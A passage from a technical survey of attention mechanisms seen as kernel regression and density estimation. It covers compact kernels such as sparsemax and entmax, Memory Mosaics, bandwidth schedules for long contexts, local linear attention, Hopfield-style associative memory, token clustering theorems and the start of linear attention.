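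For example, if three keys have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and the temperature is 0.5, the scaled scores are 1.8, 1.6 and 0.6. The sparsemax threshold is then 1.2, and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. An Epanechnikov kernel with $h^2=0.8$ gives the same weights. The squared distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4, so the kernel heights are 0.75, 0.5 and 0 before normalization. Softmax would give weights of 0.47, 0.39 and 0.14. If a second key with score 0.8 joins the set, $h^2$ falls to 0.67, so the window narrows where keys are crowded. This bandwidth depends only on the keys, whereas choosing a bandwidth by predicting hidden observations also uses the responses.

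Without the unit-length condition, the same algebra gives each key its own radius, with square $|q|^2+|k_i|^2-2\tau\theta$. A longer key therefore has a larger radius, whereas in softmax attention its weight is multiplied by a larger factor.

Raising the Epanechnikov kernel to a power $r$ gives it a smoother edge. Santos and colleagues prove that these kernels, with the bandwidth again chosen so that the weights sum to one, produce a known family of rules called α-entmax, with $\alpha=1+1/r$.

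| Power $r$ | Kernel | Attention rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epanechnikov | sparsemax (α = 2) |
| 2 | Biweight | 1.5-entmax |
| 3 | Triweight | 4/3-entmax |
| $r\to\infty$ | Gaussian | softmax (α = 1) |

The last row follows from the limit $(1-x/r)^r\to e^{-x}$.

Nearest-neighbour methods also give some keys a weight of exactly zero. Top-$k$ softmax applies softmax to only the $k$ highest scores. For unit vectors, the highest scores belong to the nearest keys, so this is Gaussian kernel regression on the $k$ nearest neighbours. Santos and colleagues also propose ReLUmax, which keeps every key whose score is within a fixed margin of the highest. It always keeps the highest-scoring key, so the average is never 0/0.

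### Memory Mosaics

Santos and colleagues tested these rules in the shared-vector architecture that Zhang, Nolte and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Memory Mosaics*. In this architecture, a stored value also reflects the next token, so each head is a small regression that predicts something about upcoming tokens from recent ones.

This arrangement lets a single layer do the common task of completing a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "a b" and later another "a", and the model should predict "b". In a Memory Mosaic, the second "a" matches the first one's key, and the value stored there already includes "b". A transformer needs two layers of attention because its value at the first "a" cannot contain a later token. The Memory Mosaic also has no position encoding, but its keys, which are fading averages of recent inputs, retain some information about local order.

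Zhang and colleagues use a toy problem to show why several small regressions can beat one large one. A network with 54 parameters must predict the positions of three moons that orbit a planet with different periods. With periods of 4, 5 and 7 days, a single memory that matches all three positions at once needs 140 days of data to cover every joint configuration. Three memories that each follow one moon need only 7 days, the longest period. In the experiment, the single-memory network became accurate only after the full joint cycle, while the three-memory network learned to assign one moon to each memory and became accurate after the longest single period. Kernel regression needs far fewer observations in a few dimensions than in many, which is a reason to use several heads. Zhang and colleagues only conjecture that standard transformers divide their work in a similar way.

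Memory Mosaics and transformers of the same size reached nearly identical losses on a corpus of simple children's stories written by a language model, except that the shallowest Memory Mosaics did slightly better. Zhang and colleagues also tested the same models on Simple English Wikipedia, which neither had been trained on. The transformer's predictions stopped improving after 100 to 150 tokens of each article, and the Memory Mosaic predicted better than the transformer from about the fiftieth token on.

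Santos and colleagues replaced the Gaussian in this architecture with compact kernels. On the 475-million-token story corpus, α-entmax had a lower validation loss than softmax with one layer and with eight. With twelve layers, nearly all the rules tied, though normalised ReLU and the plain average of the $k$ nearest keys still did worse.

Another test, RegBench, is built from random artificial languages. The model sees 10 to 20 strings from one language and must predict the last token. The table gives accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the distance between the predicted and true distributions, where lower is better.

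| Model | 1,000 training examples | 40,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 54.5 (62.6) | 95.5 (13.9) |
| Memory Mosaic, softmax | 93.9 (34.1) | 95.4 (14.2) |
| Memory Mosaic, sparsemax | 94.2 (32.5) | 95.4 (14.0) |
| Memory Mosaic, 1.5-entmax | 93.8 (33.0) | 95.5 (13.8) |
| Memory Mosaic, normalised ReLU | 84.3 (43.6) | 93.3 (18.6) |
| Memory Mosaic, average of 16 nearest keys | 84.6 (41.1) | 86.4 (26.4) |

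With little data, the choice of architecture mattered far more than the choice between softmax and sparsemax, which differ by 0.3 points. The transformer had caught up to 92.4% by 2,500 examples. Normalised ReLU, which has a fixed bandwidth, and sparsemax, which has an adaptive one, differ by ten points at 1,000 examples. This suggests that adapting the bandwidth matters more than the kernel's shape. Santos and colleagues tuned the training settings for the Gaussian kernel and reused them for the others, which if anything favours softmax. All their models have fewer than a billion parameters.

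The layer must still compute a key's score before it can discard the key, so exact zeros do not by themselves make attention fast. Santos and colleagues point to specialised code that can match the fastest softmax implementations when most weights are zero, but they expect little gain in speed at their context lengths of a few hundred to a few thousand tokens.

### Bandwidth and context length

Suppose one key is relevant to a query and the other $n-1$ are not. Let the relevant score exceed the others by $g$ after division by the temperature. Softmax gives the relevant key a weight of

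$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+n-1}.$$

With $g=7$, the relevant key's weight is 52% among 1,000 keys and 1% among 100,000. In the larger set, each irrelevant key has little weight but together they have 99% of it, which is called *attention dispersion*. To keep the relevant key's weight constant, $g$ must grow roughly as $\log n$, so the temperature must fall as the context gets longer.

A compact kernel avoids the problem without changing the temperature. With the same scores, sparsemax gives the relevant key a weight of exactly 1 whenever $g\ge1$. For smaller gaps the weight is $g+(1-g)/n$, which never drops below $g$, however many irrelevant keys there are.

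The results of the length tests by Santos and colleagues agree with this calculation. The researchers trained small models on sequences of up to 64 tokens, each containing a list of key–value pairs followed by queries for four of the values. The table gives the share of test sequences that the models answered without error, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Training length | 16 times longer | 64 times longer |
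|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, with a position bias towards nearby tokens | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Memory Mosaic, top-32 softmax | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Memory Mosaic, Epanechnikov | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Memory Mosaic, 4/3-entmax | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

The advantage depends on the task. The 4/3-entmax model sorted lists of twice the training length almost perfectly (0.98) but failed at four times (0.07). It reversed lists of 1.5 times the training length only 26% of the time. Results also varied between runs. Normalised ReLU averaged 0.31 on the recall task at 64 times the training length, although its best run reached 0.94.

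The other remedy is to keep the Gaussian and narrow it as the context grows. In *Memory Mosaics at scale*, Zhang and Bottou (2025) multiply the scores by $\beta=\beta_1n^{a}+\beta_0$, where $n$ is the number of stored pairs and the three constants are learned, with $a$ between 0 and 1. They took the idea from the statistical rule for the best bandwidth, $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, which corresponds to an exponent of $2/(d+4)$ for $\beta$. That exponent is only 0.03 in 64 dimensions, so the rule supports increasing $\beta$ with $n$ more than it supports any particular rate of increase. By the dispersion argument, $\beta$ needs to grow only logarithmically, and any positive power of $n$ eventually exceeds that. Santos and colleagues cite Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax and work by Vasylenko and colleagues as other proposals that tie the bandwidth to context length.

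Zhang and Bottou trained a Memory Mosaic with 9.9 billion parameters and a transformer with 8.8 billion, each on a trillion tokens. Both averaged 52.2% across 19 common language benchmarks. On thirteen of those benchmarks, removing long-range memory from the trained Memory Mosaic lowered its average only from 56.8% to 56.6%, so these tasks barely require it.

The models performed differently on tasks that depend on new information in the prompt. When asked about one of many unrelated articles in a 32,000-token prompt, the Memory Mosaic was right 53.4% of the time, the transformer 41.1%, and a transformer trained on eight trillion tokens 46.9%. The Memory Mosaic also classified texts better from examples in the prompt. The eight-trillion-token transformer matched it when the labels were meaningful words, but not when they were arbitrary, such as "class 1".

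These results do not isolate the effect of the bandwidth schedule, because the same model also introduced content-dependent key features and separate memories for near and far tokens, on top of the shared query and key. Adding only the near/far split to a small transformer did not improve its learning from examples in the prompt.

The width can also differ from key to key. *Robust Filter Attention* (Racioppo, 2026) treats each earlier token as a noisy observation of a hidden state that drifts over time. The further back a token lies, the more the state may have changed since, so the model computes a variance for each distance in the text. Attention weights then fall with the gap between query and key, measured relative to that variance, as $(1+\text{gap}^2/\nu)^{-\kappa}$. This Student-t shape has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the opposite of a compact kernel. Racioppo nevertheless reports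 stable perplexity on contexts longer than those in training, where rotary encoding degraded sharply. Tail shape therefore cannot be the only thing that matters for long contexts, and the dependence on distance in the text is a likely reason for the stability.

### From a local average to a local line

Lopsided data bias kernel regression most at the edge, where all the neighbours lie on one side. For example, the points $(0, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$ lie on a straight line. For a prediction at $x=2$, a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 gives them weights of 0.135, 0.607 and 1. The weighted average of their responses is 1.50, but the line passes through 2.

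Edges are common in high dimensions. In a 64-dimensional ball, about 96% of the volume lies within the outermost 5% of the radius.

Local linear regression removes this error by fitting a line near the query instead of a constant. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, describe attention in general as a layer that fits a function to the stored key–value pairs and then evaluates it at the query. Within this scheme softmax attention fits a constant. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, fit a constant $b$ plus a slope matrix $W$, choosing them to minimise

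$$\sum_{i}w_i\,|v_i-b-W(k_i-q)|^2+\lambda|W|^2,\qquad w_i=\exp(q\cdot k_i/\tau),$$

up to a constant factor on the penalty. The output is $b$, the height of the line at the query. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the slope from growing without control. The solution is still a weighted average of the values, but each weight gets a correction:

$$w_i\,(1-z_i\cdot\rho),\qquad z_i=k_i-q,\qquad \rho=\Big(\sum_j w_jz_jz_j^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_j w_jz_j,$$

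divided by the total. In the three-point example, with $\lambda=0$, the shares become −0.07, 0.13 and 0.93, and the prediction is exactly 2. The negative share is essential here, because it lets the output move beyond the range that an average with positive weights allows. As $\lambda$ grows the slope vanishes and softmax attention returns. As the temperature grows instead, every query shares one linear fit.

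Zuo and colleagues compare error rates for $n$ independent observations in $d$ dimensions. If the true function is not linear, the error of a single linear fit for all queries does not vanish as $n$ grows. The squared error of the local average shrinks no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ when the function is steep enough at the boundary, while that of the local line shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. At these rates, halving the squared error in 64 dimensions takes about 5 million times more data for the average and 130,000 times more for the line. The theorem therefore ranks the methods but does not predict a gain at realistic context lengths, unless the keys lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. It also assumes independent observations, and the keys of a real text are not independent.

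With this improvement, every query has its own $d\times d$ matrix to invert, and storing all of them would take memory proportional to $nd^2$. Zuo and colleagues solve the equations iteratively without storing the matrices, which reduces the working memory to the order of $nd$, but each iteration must process all the keys again.

The tests of local linear attention used only synthetic tasks. In one, the linear rule behind a sequence of 1,024 pairs changes at regular intervals. Before the first change, a single global linear fit did better than local linear attention. After it, local linear attention had the lowest error, and its error kept falling within each segment, while softmax attention did not benefit from the extra data. This task favors local linear fits because its data are piecewise linear. Local linear attention also led on a recall task, but only matched softmax attention at tracking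 a series of swaps.

Scaling the method to language models required removing the solver. In *Parallax*, Zuo, Pai and colleagues (2026) found the exact version hard to balance because a large $\lambda$ turns it back into softmax and a small one makes it numerically unstable. They rewrote its output as the softmax average minus a correction, $C\rho$, where $C$ is the attention-weighted covariance between values and keys. Parallax keeps this form but computes $\rho$ by multiplying the token's vector by a fourth learned matrix. It also drops a scaling factor that could grow without limit once $\rho$ no longer solves the regression.

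The models have 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 79 and 157 billion tokens. The table gives perplexity on two standard text sets and average accuracy across several question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | LAMBADA perplexity | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, AdamW, softmax | 26.63 | 25.30 | 52.61 |
| 0.6B, AdamW, Parallax | 26.59 | 25.01 | 52.68 |
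| 0.6B, Muon, softmax | 22.15 | 23.43 | 54.54 |
| 0.6B, Muon, softmax with matched parameters | 22.35 | 23.36 | 54.90 |
| 0.6B, Muon, Parallax with matched compute | 20.29 | 22.49 | 55.79 |
| 0.6B, Muon, Parallax | 18.56 | 22.25 | 55.99 |
| 1.7B, Muon, softmax | 13.07 | 18.11 | 61.43 |
| 1.7B, Muon, Parallax | 10.80 | 17.08 | 62.45 |

AdamW and Muon are procedures for updating a network's weights. Muon rescales each update so that it changes a matrix equally strongly in all directions. The two controls show that neither extra parameters nor extra computation accounts for the gain. But the gain nearly disappears with AdamW. When Zuo and colleagues added a learned gate that could switch the correction off, training with AdamW mostly closed the gate, to about 0.26, while training with Muon opened it.

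Parallax has the form of local linear regression, but it learns $\rho$ instead of solving a least-squares problem for it. It is therefore not guaranteed to recover a straight line, and the theorem on error rates does not cover it. The language-model results support adding a covariance correction to attention, but they do not establish that the softmax models were losing accuracy because of boundary bias.

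### Learning the kernel

All the rules above fix the kernel's form in advance and leave training to find the queries and keys. Badiei Khuzani, Honnaiah and colleagues (2026), in *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers*, learn the kernel itself. They write it as an average of products,

$$K(x,x')=\frac1N\sum_{m=1}^{N}\varphi_{\omega_m}(x)\,\varphi_{\omega_m}(x'),$$

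where each $\omega_m$ sets the parameters of one feature. Methods of this type usually draw the $\omega_m$ at random and leave them alone. Badiei Khuzani and colleagues treat them as particles that move to lower an energy with two terms. The first rewards features that give inputs with the same label similar values and inputs with different labels different values. The second makes particles repel one another, as electric charges do, so that they do not all settle on the same feature. Random noise in each step helps the particles explore. After this stage, which takes a fifth of the training steps, they freeze the features and train the rest of the network as usual. Since the kernel has a finite feature map, attention's cost grows linearly with sequence length.

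The evidence comes from two-layer text classifiers. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive, the best learned kernel reached 81.9% accuracy and standard softmax attention 80.5%. The same type of feature with random parameters reached 81.4%, so most of the gain did not come from learning. On SST-2's public validation set of 872 sentences, this 0.5-point difference would be four sentences. Learning the features raised accuracy for only three of the seven feature types on SST-2, but for six of the seven on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. On QQP, however, the best learned kernel reached 79.1%, below softmax at 80.1%. Learning the kernel also roughly doubled the training time.

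## What does the density estimate in the softmax denominator tell us?

The softmax denominator is, up to a known factor, a kernel density estimate of the keys at the query, so it measures how crowded the keys are there. Attention divides by this number, so its output no longer shows how close the nearest keys were. When the values equal the keys, attention moves the query uphill, towards a peak of the estimated density. This connects attention to models of associative memory and to theorems about tokens that pass through many attention layers.

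### Dividing by the density

If all the keys have length $r$, summing the earlier expansion of $\exp(q\cdot k/\tau)$ over the keys gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\tau}\right)=\exp\!\left(\frac{|q|^2+r^2}{2\tau}\right)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|q-k_i|^2}{2\tau}\right).$$

The sum on the right is the Gaussian density estimate at $q$, with bandwidth $\sqrt\tau$, times the constant $n(2\pi\tau)^{d/2}$. If the keys differ in length, each Gaussian in the sum is multiplied by the factor $\omega_i$ from the regression form of attention. The factor in front of the sum grows with the query's length, so the raw denominator can rise while the density falls. The table shows this for the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) at temperature 1.

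| Query | Denominator | Density, relative to the first row | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3.3 | 1 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| (5, 5) | 297 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.50, 0.50 |
| (−5, −5) | 0.013 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.50, 0.50 |
| (10, 5) | 22,175 | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.99, 0.01 |

The queries (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 5) produce the same output, although the density at (5, 5) is about 600 million times lower. The query (10, 5) is farthest from the keys and has the most concentrated weights. A weight close to 1 can therefore mean either that a key matches the query, or that the query is far from every key and one key scores somewhat higher than the others. The variance of a kernel regression rises as the density falls, so a statistician would report a very large standard error for a prediction at (10, 5), whereas an attention layer outputs only the weighted average.

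Most transformers rescale each token's vector, which limits how far a query can lie from the keys. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) points out that when queries and keys all have length 1, the average of $\exp(q\cdot k_i/\tau)$ lies between $e^{-1/\tau}$ and $e^{1/\tau}$. The density estimate can therefore vary by a factor of at most 7.4 at temperature 1 and about 500 million at temperature 0.1.

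If we divide by the number of keys $n$ instead of the softmax denominator, the output for unit vectors is the softmax average multiplied by a number proportional to the density of keys near the query. A query far from all the keys therefore gets a small output. Geshkovski and colleagues introduced this rule as a substitute for softmax that makes proofs easier, not as a design for language models. Adding an extra key with a fixed score and a value of zero has a similar effect, because that key gets most of the weight when the other keys score low. Trained models often develop something like this, which researchers call an attention sink.

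In Racioppo's filter attention, the denominator is the total precision, the inverse of the estimate's variance. This would be a natural measure of confidence, but the formula overstates it, and by more in longer contexts, because it treats the errors of different tokens as independent when they share noise. Like softmax, the layer also divides by this total. The denominator is also useful computationally because fast density estimation algorithms can approximate it.

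### Attention as a step uphill

Write $\beta=1/\tau$ and define, for a query $\xi$,

$$F(\xi)=\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(\beta\,k_i\cdot\xi)-\frac{\beta}{2}|\xi|^2 .$$

Completing the square gives $e^{F(\xi)}=\sum_i\omega_i\exp(-\beta|\xi-k_i|^2/2)$. So $F$ is the logarithm of a Gaussian density estimate in which long keys have taller bumps, up to a constant. Its gradient is

$$\nabla F(\xi)=\beta\,\big(m(\xi)-\xi\big),\qquad m(\xi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{softmax}_i(\beta\,k_i\cdot\xi)\,k_i .$$

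A gradient step of size $1/\beta$ moves $\xi$ to $\xi+(m(\xi)-\xi)=m(\xi)$, which is the output of an attention layer whose values equal its keys. Statisticians call the repeated step *mean shift* and use it to find clusters by moving each point to the weighted mean of the data around it until it reaches a peak of the density.

Every step that moves the query raises the density. The log-sum-exp term is convex, so it lies above its tangent at $\xi$, and applying this bound to the step from $\xi$ to $m$ gives $F(m)-F(\xi)\ge\frac{\beta}{2}|m-\xi|^2$.

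For two keys on a line, at −1 and 1, the softmax average for a query $\xi$ is $\tanh(\beta\xi)$. With $\beta=2$, repeated averaging moves a query from 0.5 to 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95, and it settles at 0.9575. With $\beta=0.5$, the same query moves to 0.24 and 0.12 and approaches 0, the midpoint. The density has two peaks if $\beta$ exceeds 1, that is, if the bandwidth is less than half the distance between the keys. Otherwise the two peaks merge into one.

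A transformer differs from mean shift in two ways. First, its values come from a separate matrix. If each value is a fixed linear function of its key, the layer takes the uphill step and then applies that function. But keys have far fewer entries than tokens, so the values generally contain information that the keys lack. Second, the residual connection adds $m$ to $\xi$, whereas mean shift replaces $\xi$ with $m$. Rescaling the sum to a fixed length largely corrects for this, because the part of $m$ along $\xi$ does not change the sum's direction, and the remaining part points uphill on the density along the sphere. Geshkovski and colleagues note that this also holds for learned matrices, provided that the product of the query and key matrices is symmetric and equals the value matrix. If the product equals minus the value matrix, tokens move downhill and spread apart.

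### Stored patterns as peaks

John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory stores patterns as low points of an energy function. Given a damaged pattern, the network lowers its energy step by step until it settles, ideally at the original. A network of $d$ binary units can store about $0.138\,d$ random patterns and recall them with small errors. Later versions used steeper functions in the energy, and an exponential raised the capacity to $2^{d/2}$ binary patterns.

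Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to continuous vectors. Apart from a constant, their energy is

$$E(\xi)=-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(\beta\,k_i\cdot\xi)+\frac12|\xi|^2=-\frac{F(\xi)}{\beta},$$

so its low points are the peaks of the weighted density. Their update is $\xi\mapsto m(\xi)$, the attention step. They prove that the energy always converges to its value at a stationary point, which may be a minimum or a saddle.

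Their best-known result concerns capacity. It takes patterns drawn at random from a sphere of radius $K\sqrt{d-1}$. A pattern counts as stored if it has a ball around it, separate from the balls of the other patterns, from which every query converges to one fixed point. With probability at least $1-p$, the number of stored patterns is

$$N\ge\sqrt p\;c^{(d-1)/4},$$

where $c$ depends on $\beta$, $K$, $d$ and $p$, and must be at least $(2/\sqrt p)^{4/(d-1)}$.

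The bound grows exponentially with dimension, but it starts low. Ramsauer and colleagues give two sets of constants for $\beta=1$ and $p=0.001$. The formula guarantees about 7 patterns with $K=3$ and $d=20$, where $c$ is 3.15, and about 11 with $K=1$ and $d=75$, where $c$ is 1.37. Keeping $K=3$ and raising $d$ to 64 gives about 1.7 million. The theorem guarantees nothing for an untrained transformer with the usual settings. For 64-dimensional keys whose entries have variance 1, $K$ is about 1 and $\beta$ is 1/8, so $c$ is about 1.15, below the required 1.30. Training can change this by lengthening queries and keys.

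Retrieval takes a single step when the patterns are well separated, so it is reasonable to compare it with one attention layer. Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between $k_i\cdot k_i$ and the largest $k_i\cdot k_j$ over $j\neq i$, and let $M$ be the length of the longest pattern. If the query and the fixed point are both within $1/(2\beta M)$ of $k_i$, one update brings the query within $2e(N-1)M\exp(-\beta\Delta_i)$ of $k_i$.

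The keys of a text are neither random nor evenly separated. Groups of similar keys produce what Ramsauer and colleagues call metastable states, fixed points near the average of a group. To see which regime trained models use, they took pretrained BERT models, which are early transformers without a causal mask, and counted how many of a head's largest weights are needed to reach 90% of the total. In the lower layers, many heads needed more than half of the tokens. In the last layers, the typical number was between 1/32 and 1/8 of the tokens, or 16 to 64 in a text of 512. Most heads therefore averaged over many tokens instead of retrieving one. The count measures only how spread out the weights are, not whether the heads' outputs lie near fixed points of the energy.

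### Exact retrieval with a compact kernel

In the two-key example, the query settled at 0.9575 and never reached the key at 1, because the Gaussian bump of the other key extends everywhere and pulls the peak inwards. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, replaced the Gaussian by the Epanechnikov kernel:

$$E(\xi)=-\frac1\beta\log\Big(\varepsilon+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-\tfrac{\beta}{2}|\xi-k_i|^2\big]_+\Big).$$

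Each pattern now affects only queries within a radius of $\sqrt{2/\beta}$. The constant $\varepsilon$ can be zero, but a small positive value keeps the energy finite where no pattern is in range.

If the radius is $r-\Delta$, where $r$ is the smallest distance between two patterns, the network can exactly retrieve a pattern from any query within $\Delta$ of it. Such a query is at least $r-\Delta$ from every other pattern, so only the nearest pattern acts on it, and the energy falls most steeply towards that pattern. A gradient step of the right size then reaches it exactly. Hoover and colleagues prove that the number of random patterns the network can store this way still grows exponentially with dimension.

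The network's energy also has low points where no pattern is stored. Suppose the keys are again at −1 and 1 and the radius is 1.5. A query between −0.5 and 0.5 is in range of both keys and moves to their midpoint, 0. A query between 0.5 and 2.5 moves to exactly 1, and one between −2.5 and −0.5 moves to exactly −1, so two patterns give three low points. Hoover and colleagues prove that the Gaussian energy cannot both store random patterns exactly and have extra low points. Queries beyond 2.5 in either direction do not move, so this rule distinguishes a query with no key nearby from one that has a match.

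In tests on random patterns, the extra low points outnumbered the stored patterns by orders of magnitude at some values of $\beta$, while more than 60% of the stored patterns remained retrievable. In another test, the patterns came from a mixture of ten Gaussians in eight dimensions. With 500 starting queries, the Gaussian energy produced only about ten distinct memories, while the Epanechnikov energy produced many more that were about as probable under the true distribution. When Hoover and colleagues stored encoded photographs, the extra low points decoded to plausible images, but many were blurry. The extra memories are averages of neighbouring patterns. None of the tests involved a language model.

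Changing the kernel also makes the regression weights differ from the mean-shift weights. For a density built from bumps $g(|\xi-k_i|^2)$, the mean-shift weights are proportional to $-g'$, where the derivative is taken with respect to squared distance. The derivative of an exponential is proportional to the same exponential, so Gaussian regression and Gaussian mean shift use the same weights. The Epanechnikov kernel is linear in squared distance, so its mean shift takes a plain average of all the keys in range. Normalised ReLU attention uses Epanechnikov weights, so it is both a regression with the Epanechnikov kernel and a mean-shift step uphill on a density built from the biweight kernel, the square of the Epanechnikov.

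### When every token moves

So far the keys have stayed fixed while a query moved. In a transformer, each token supplies both a query and a key, so the density changes as the tokens move toward its peaks. Tokens that gather in a region raise the density there, which attracts more tokens.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, analysed networks made only of attention layers, with no residual connections or feed-forward networks. They subtract from all tokens the one vector that best approximates them and take the size $r$ of what remains. When $r$ is zero, all tokens are identical and the matrix of tokens has rank one. For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each,

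$$r_L\le a^{(3^L-1)/2}\,r_0^{\,3^L},\qquad a=\frac{4bH}{\sqrt d},$$

where $b$ is a bound on the size of the learned matrices in every layer.

The exponent $3^L$ means each layer roughly cubes the difference between tokens. If tokens differ from a common vector by about $r$, the common part adds the same amount to every query's scores, apart from shifts that the softmax cancels. The scores therefore differ between queries only through products of two deviations, which have size $r^2$, and the averaging weights differ by about the same amount. Since the vectors being averaged differ by only about $r$, the outputs differ by about $r^3$. With $a=1$ and $r_0=0.5$, the bound after three layers is $7\times10^{-9}$. Averaging with fixed weights would shrink the differences by only a constant factor per layer. The bound proves collapse only if $a\,r_0^2<1$, though Dong and colleagues observed collapse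 well outside that range.

Residual connections slow the process enough to leave room for intermediate structure. Geshkovski and colleagues treat depth as continuous time, so that a token moves by

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\mathbf P_{x_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{softmax}_j(\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j)\,x_j ,$$

where $\mathbf P_{x_i}$ removes the component along $x_i$ and so keeps the token at length 1. The model has one head, no causal mask and no feed-forward network, and its query, key and value matrices are all the identity. The right-hand side is proportional to the gradient of the log density of the tokens along the sphere.

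In three or more dimensions, all tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, whatever the temperature. This theorem gives no rate. Rigollet's survey *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) collects the cases where one is known. If all tokens start in one open hemisphere, their distance from the common point shrinks like $Ce^{-\lambda t}$, with constants that depend on the start, the number of tokens and $\beta$. Tokens with independent random directions always share a hemisphere if there are no more tokens than dimensions. With infinitely many tokens, the distance shrinks at least at the rate $e^{-t/100}$, provided that $\beta$ is small enough and the tokens' average is not zero at the start. $\beta$ must be bounded because at large $\beta$ infinitely many tokens can converge to several clusters.

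Convergence can also be too slow to matter. Two tokens at an angle $\theta$ approach each other at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac{2\sin\theta}{1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\theta)}} .$$

Two tokens at right angles close the gap between them at about 31 degrees per unit of time when $\beta=1$. When $\beta=9$, the gap shrinks by only 1.4 degrees in 100 units. One layer corresponds to roughly one unit, so a deep network would end long before such tokens merged. *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (2025) describes the same separation of time scales for many tokens. Clusters form on a time scale proportional to $\beta$, then merge one after another on a scale exponential in $\beta$. In this model, a transformer's output is more likely to reflect the temporary clusters than the single point where the tokens eventually merge.

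### Learned weights, feed-forward networks and trained models

With other matrices, the limit takes other shapes. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) keeps the residual connections but drops the normalisation, so tokens can grow without limit and the theorems describe them after rescaling. If the value matrix is the identity and the queries and keys satisfy a positivity condition, the tokens converge from almost every starting position to the corners of a convex polytope, which usually has far fewer corners than there are tokens. If the value matrix has a single largest eigenvalue and it is positive, the tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes. For one-dimensional tokens, almost all the attention weights converge to 0 or 1 at a doubly exponential rate, and at most three tokens receive nearly all the attention.

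With a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so it moves under the value matrix alone and converges to the matrix's top eigenvector or the opposite direction. Researchers had conjectured that when the value matrix has distinct positive eigenvalues, all later tokens end at one of these two points. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) disproved this. In one example, the value matrix multiplies the two coordinates by 8 and 3, and the first token settles at (1, 0). The second can settle at (−0.8, 0.6), where it gives weight 1/3 to the first token and 2/3 to itself. Its attention output is then (−1.6, 1.2), twice its own vector, so normalisation returns it to the same place. The point is stable, and 38% of 20,000 simulated random starts ended at a configuration of this kind. In another example, three tokens stay at least 90 degrees apart. Learned queries and keys can therefore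 prevent the collapse one would expect from the value matrix alone. Yi also proves that all tokens do merge in several cases where the largest eigenvalue is repeated.

All these theorems keep the matrices the same at every depth, whereas most transformers learn new ones for each layer. The 2025 paper *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* fixes them because dynamics that vary with depth are hard to study in general. The clustering theorems also omit feed-forward networks, which can magnify small differences between tokens. In the bound of Dong and colleagues, adding such a network multiplies $a$ by the largest factor by which the network can magnify a difference, so collapse may be slower or may not follow from the bound.

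Dong and colleagues prove only that, with residual connections, there are infinitely many choices of weights for which the tokens never become more alike. Their simplest example sets the value matrices to zero, which switches attention off. Their experiments on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three transformers from 2018 and 2019, are more informative. They ran the models on 32 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens. When they removed the residual connections, the tokens quickly became nearly identical in all three models, both before and after training, but this did not happen with the connections in place. Feed-forward networks alone did not seem to help, but removing residual connections from a trained model also gives those networks inputs they were not trained on.

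Information in a network with residual connections can pass through or skip each layer, and Dong and colleagues also separated the routes this creates. On three small tasks, routes through a single attention layer accounted for most of the predictive power, and long routes did little better than guessing. The trained networks behaved like collections of shallow ones, which fits the theory that long chains of averaging lose information.

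There is little direct evidence that tokens cluster in trained models. Geshkovski and colleagues fed one Wikipedia paragraph to ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer and so comes closest to the theorems' assumptions. The inner products between tokens moved closer to 1 over its 24 layers, and closer still when they ran it for 48. Rigollet still uses this model to illustrate clustering. The measurement cannot distinguish several clusters from a large component that all the tokens share, and it does not show that models with different weights in each layer behave the same way.

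## How does replacing the softmax kernel make attention linear in length?

Softmax attention takes quadratic time because its exponential kernel must be computed separately for every pair of query and key. If the weight is instead an inner product $\varphi(q)\cdot\varphi(k)$ of finite feature vectors, the layer can sum the products of key features and values once into a matrix of fixed size, and every query can read its output from that matrix. Computation then grows linearly with the length of the text. However, the new kernel is usually much less sharply peaked than softmax, and the matrix can hold only a limited number of key–value pairs before they interfere with one another.

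### Changing the order of the sums

Let $\varphi$ turn each query and key into a vector with $C$ entries. The kernel-weighted average of the values is then

$$\frac{\sum_{i}\big(\varphi(q)\cdot\varphi(k_i)\big)\,v_i}{\sum_{j}\varphi(q)\cdot\varphi(k_j)}=\frac{\varphi(q)^{\top}S}{\varphi(q)\cdot z},\qquad S=\sum_{i}\varphi(k_i)\,v_i^{\top},\qquad z=\sum_{i}\varphi(k_i).$$

The vector $\varphi(q)$ appears in every term, so it can come outside both sums, and what remains inside does not depend on the query. $S$ is a matrix with one row per feature, and each row is the sum of the values, weighted by that feature of their keys.

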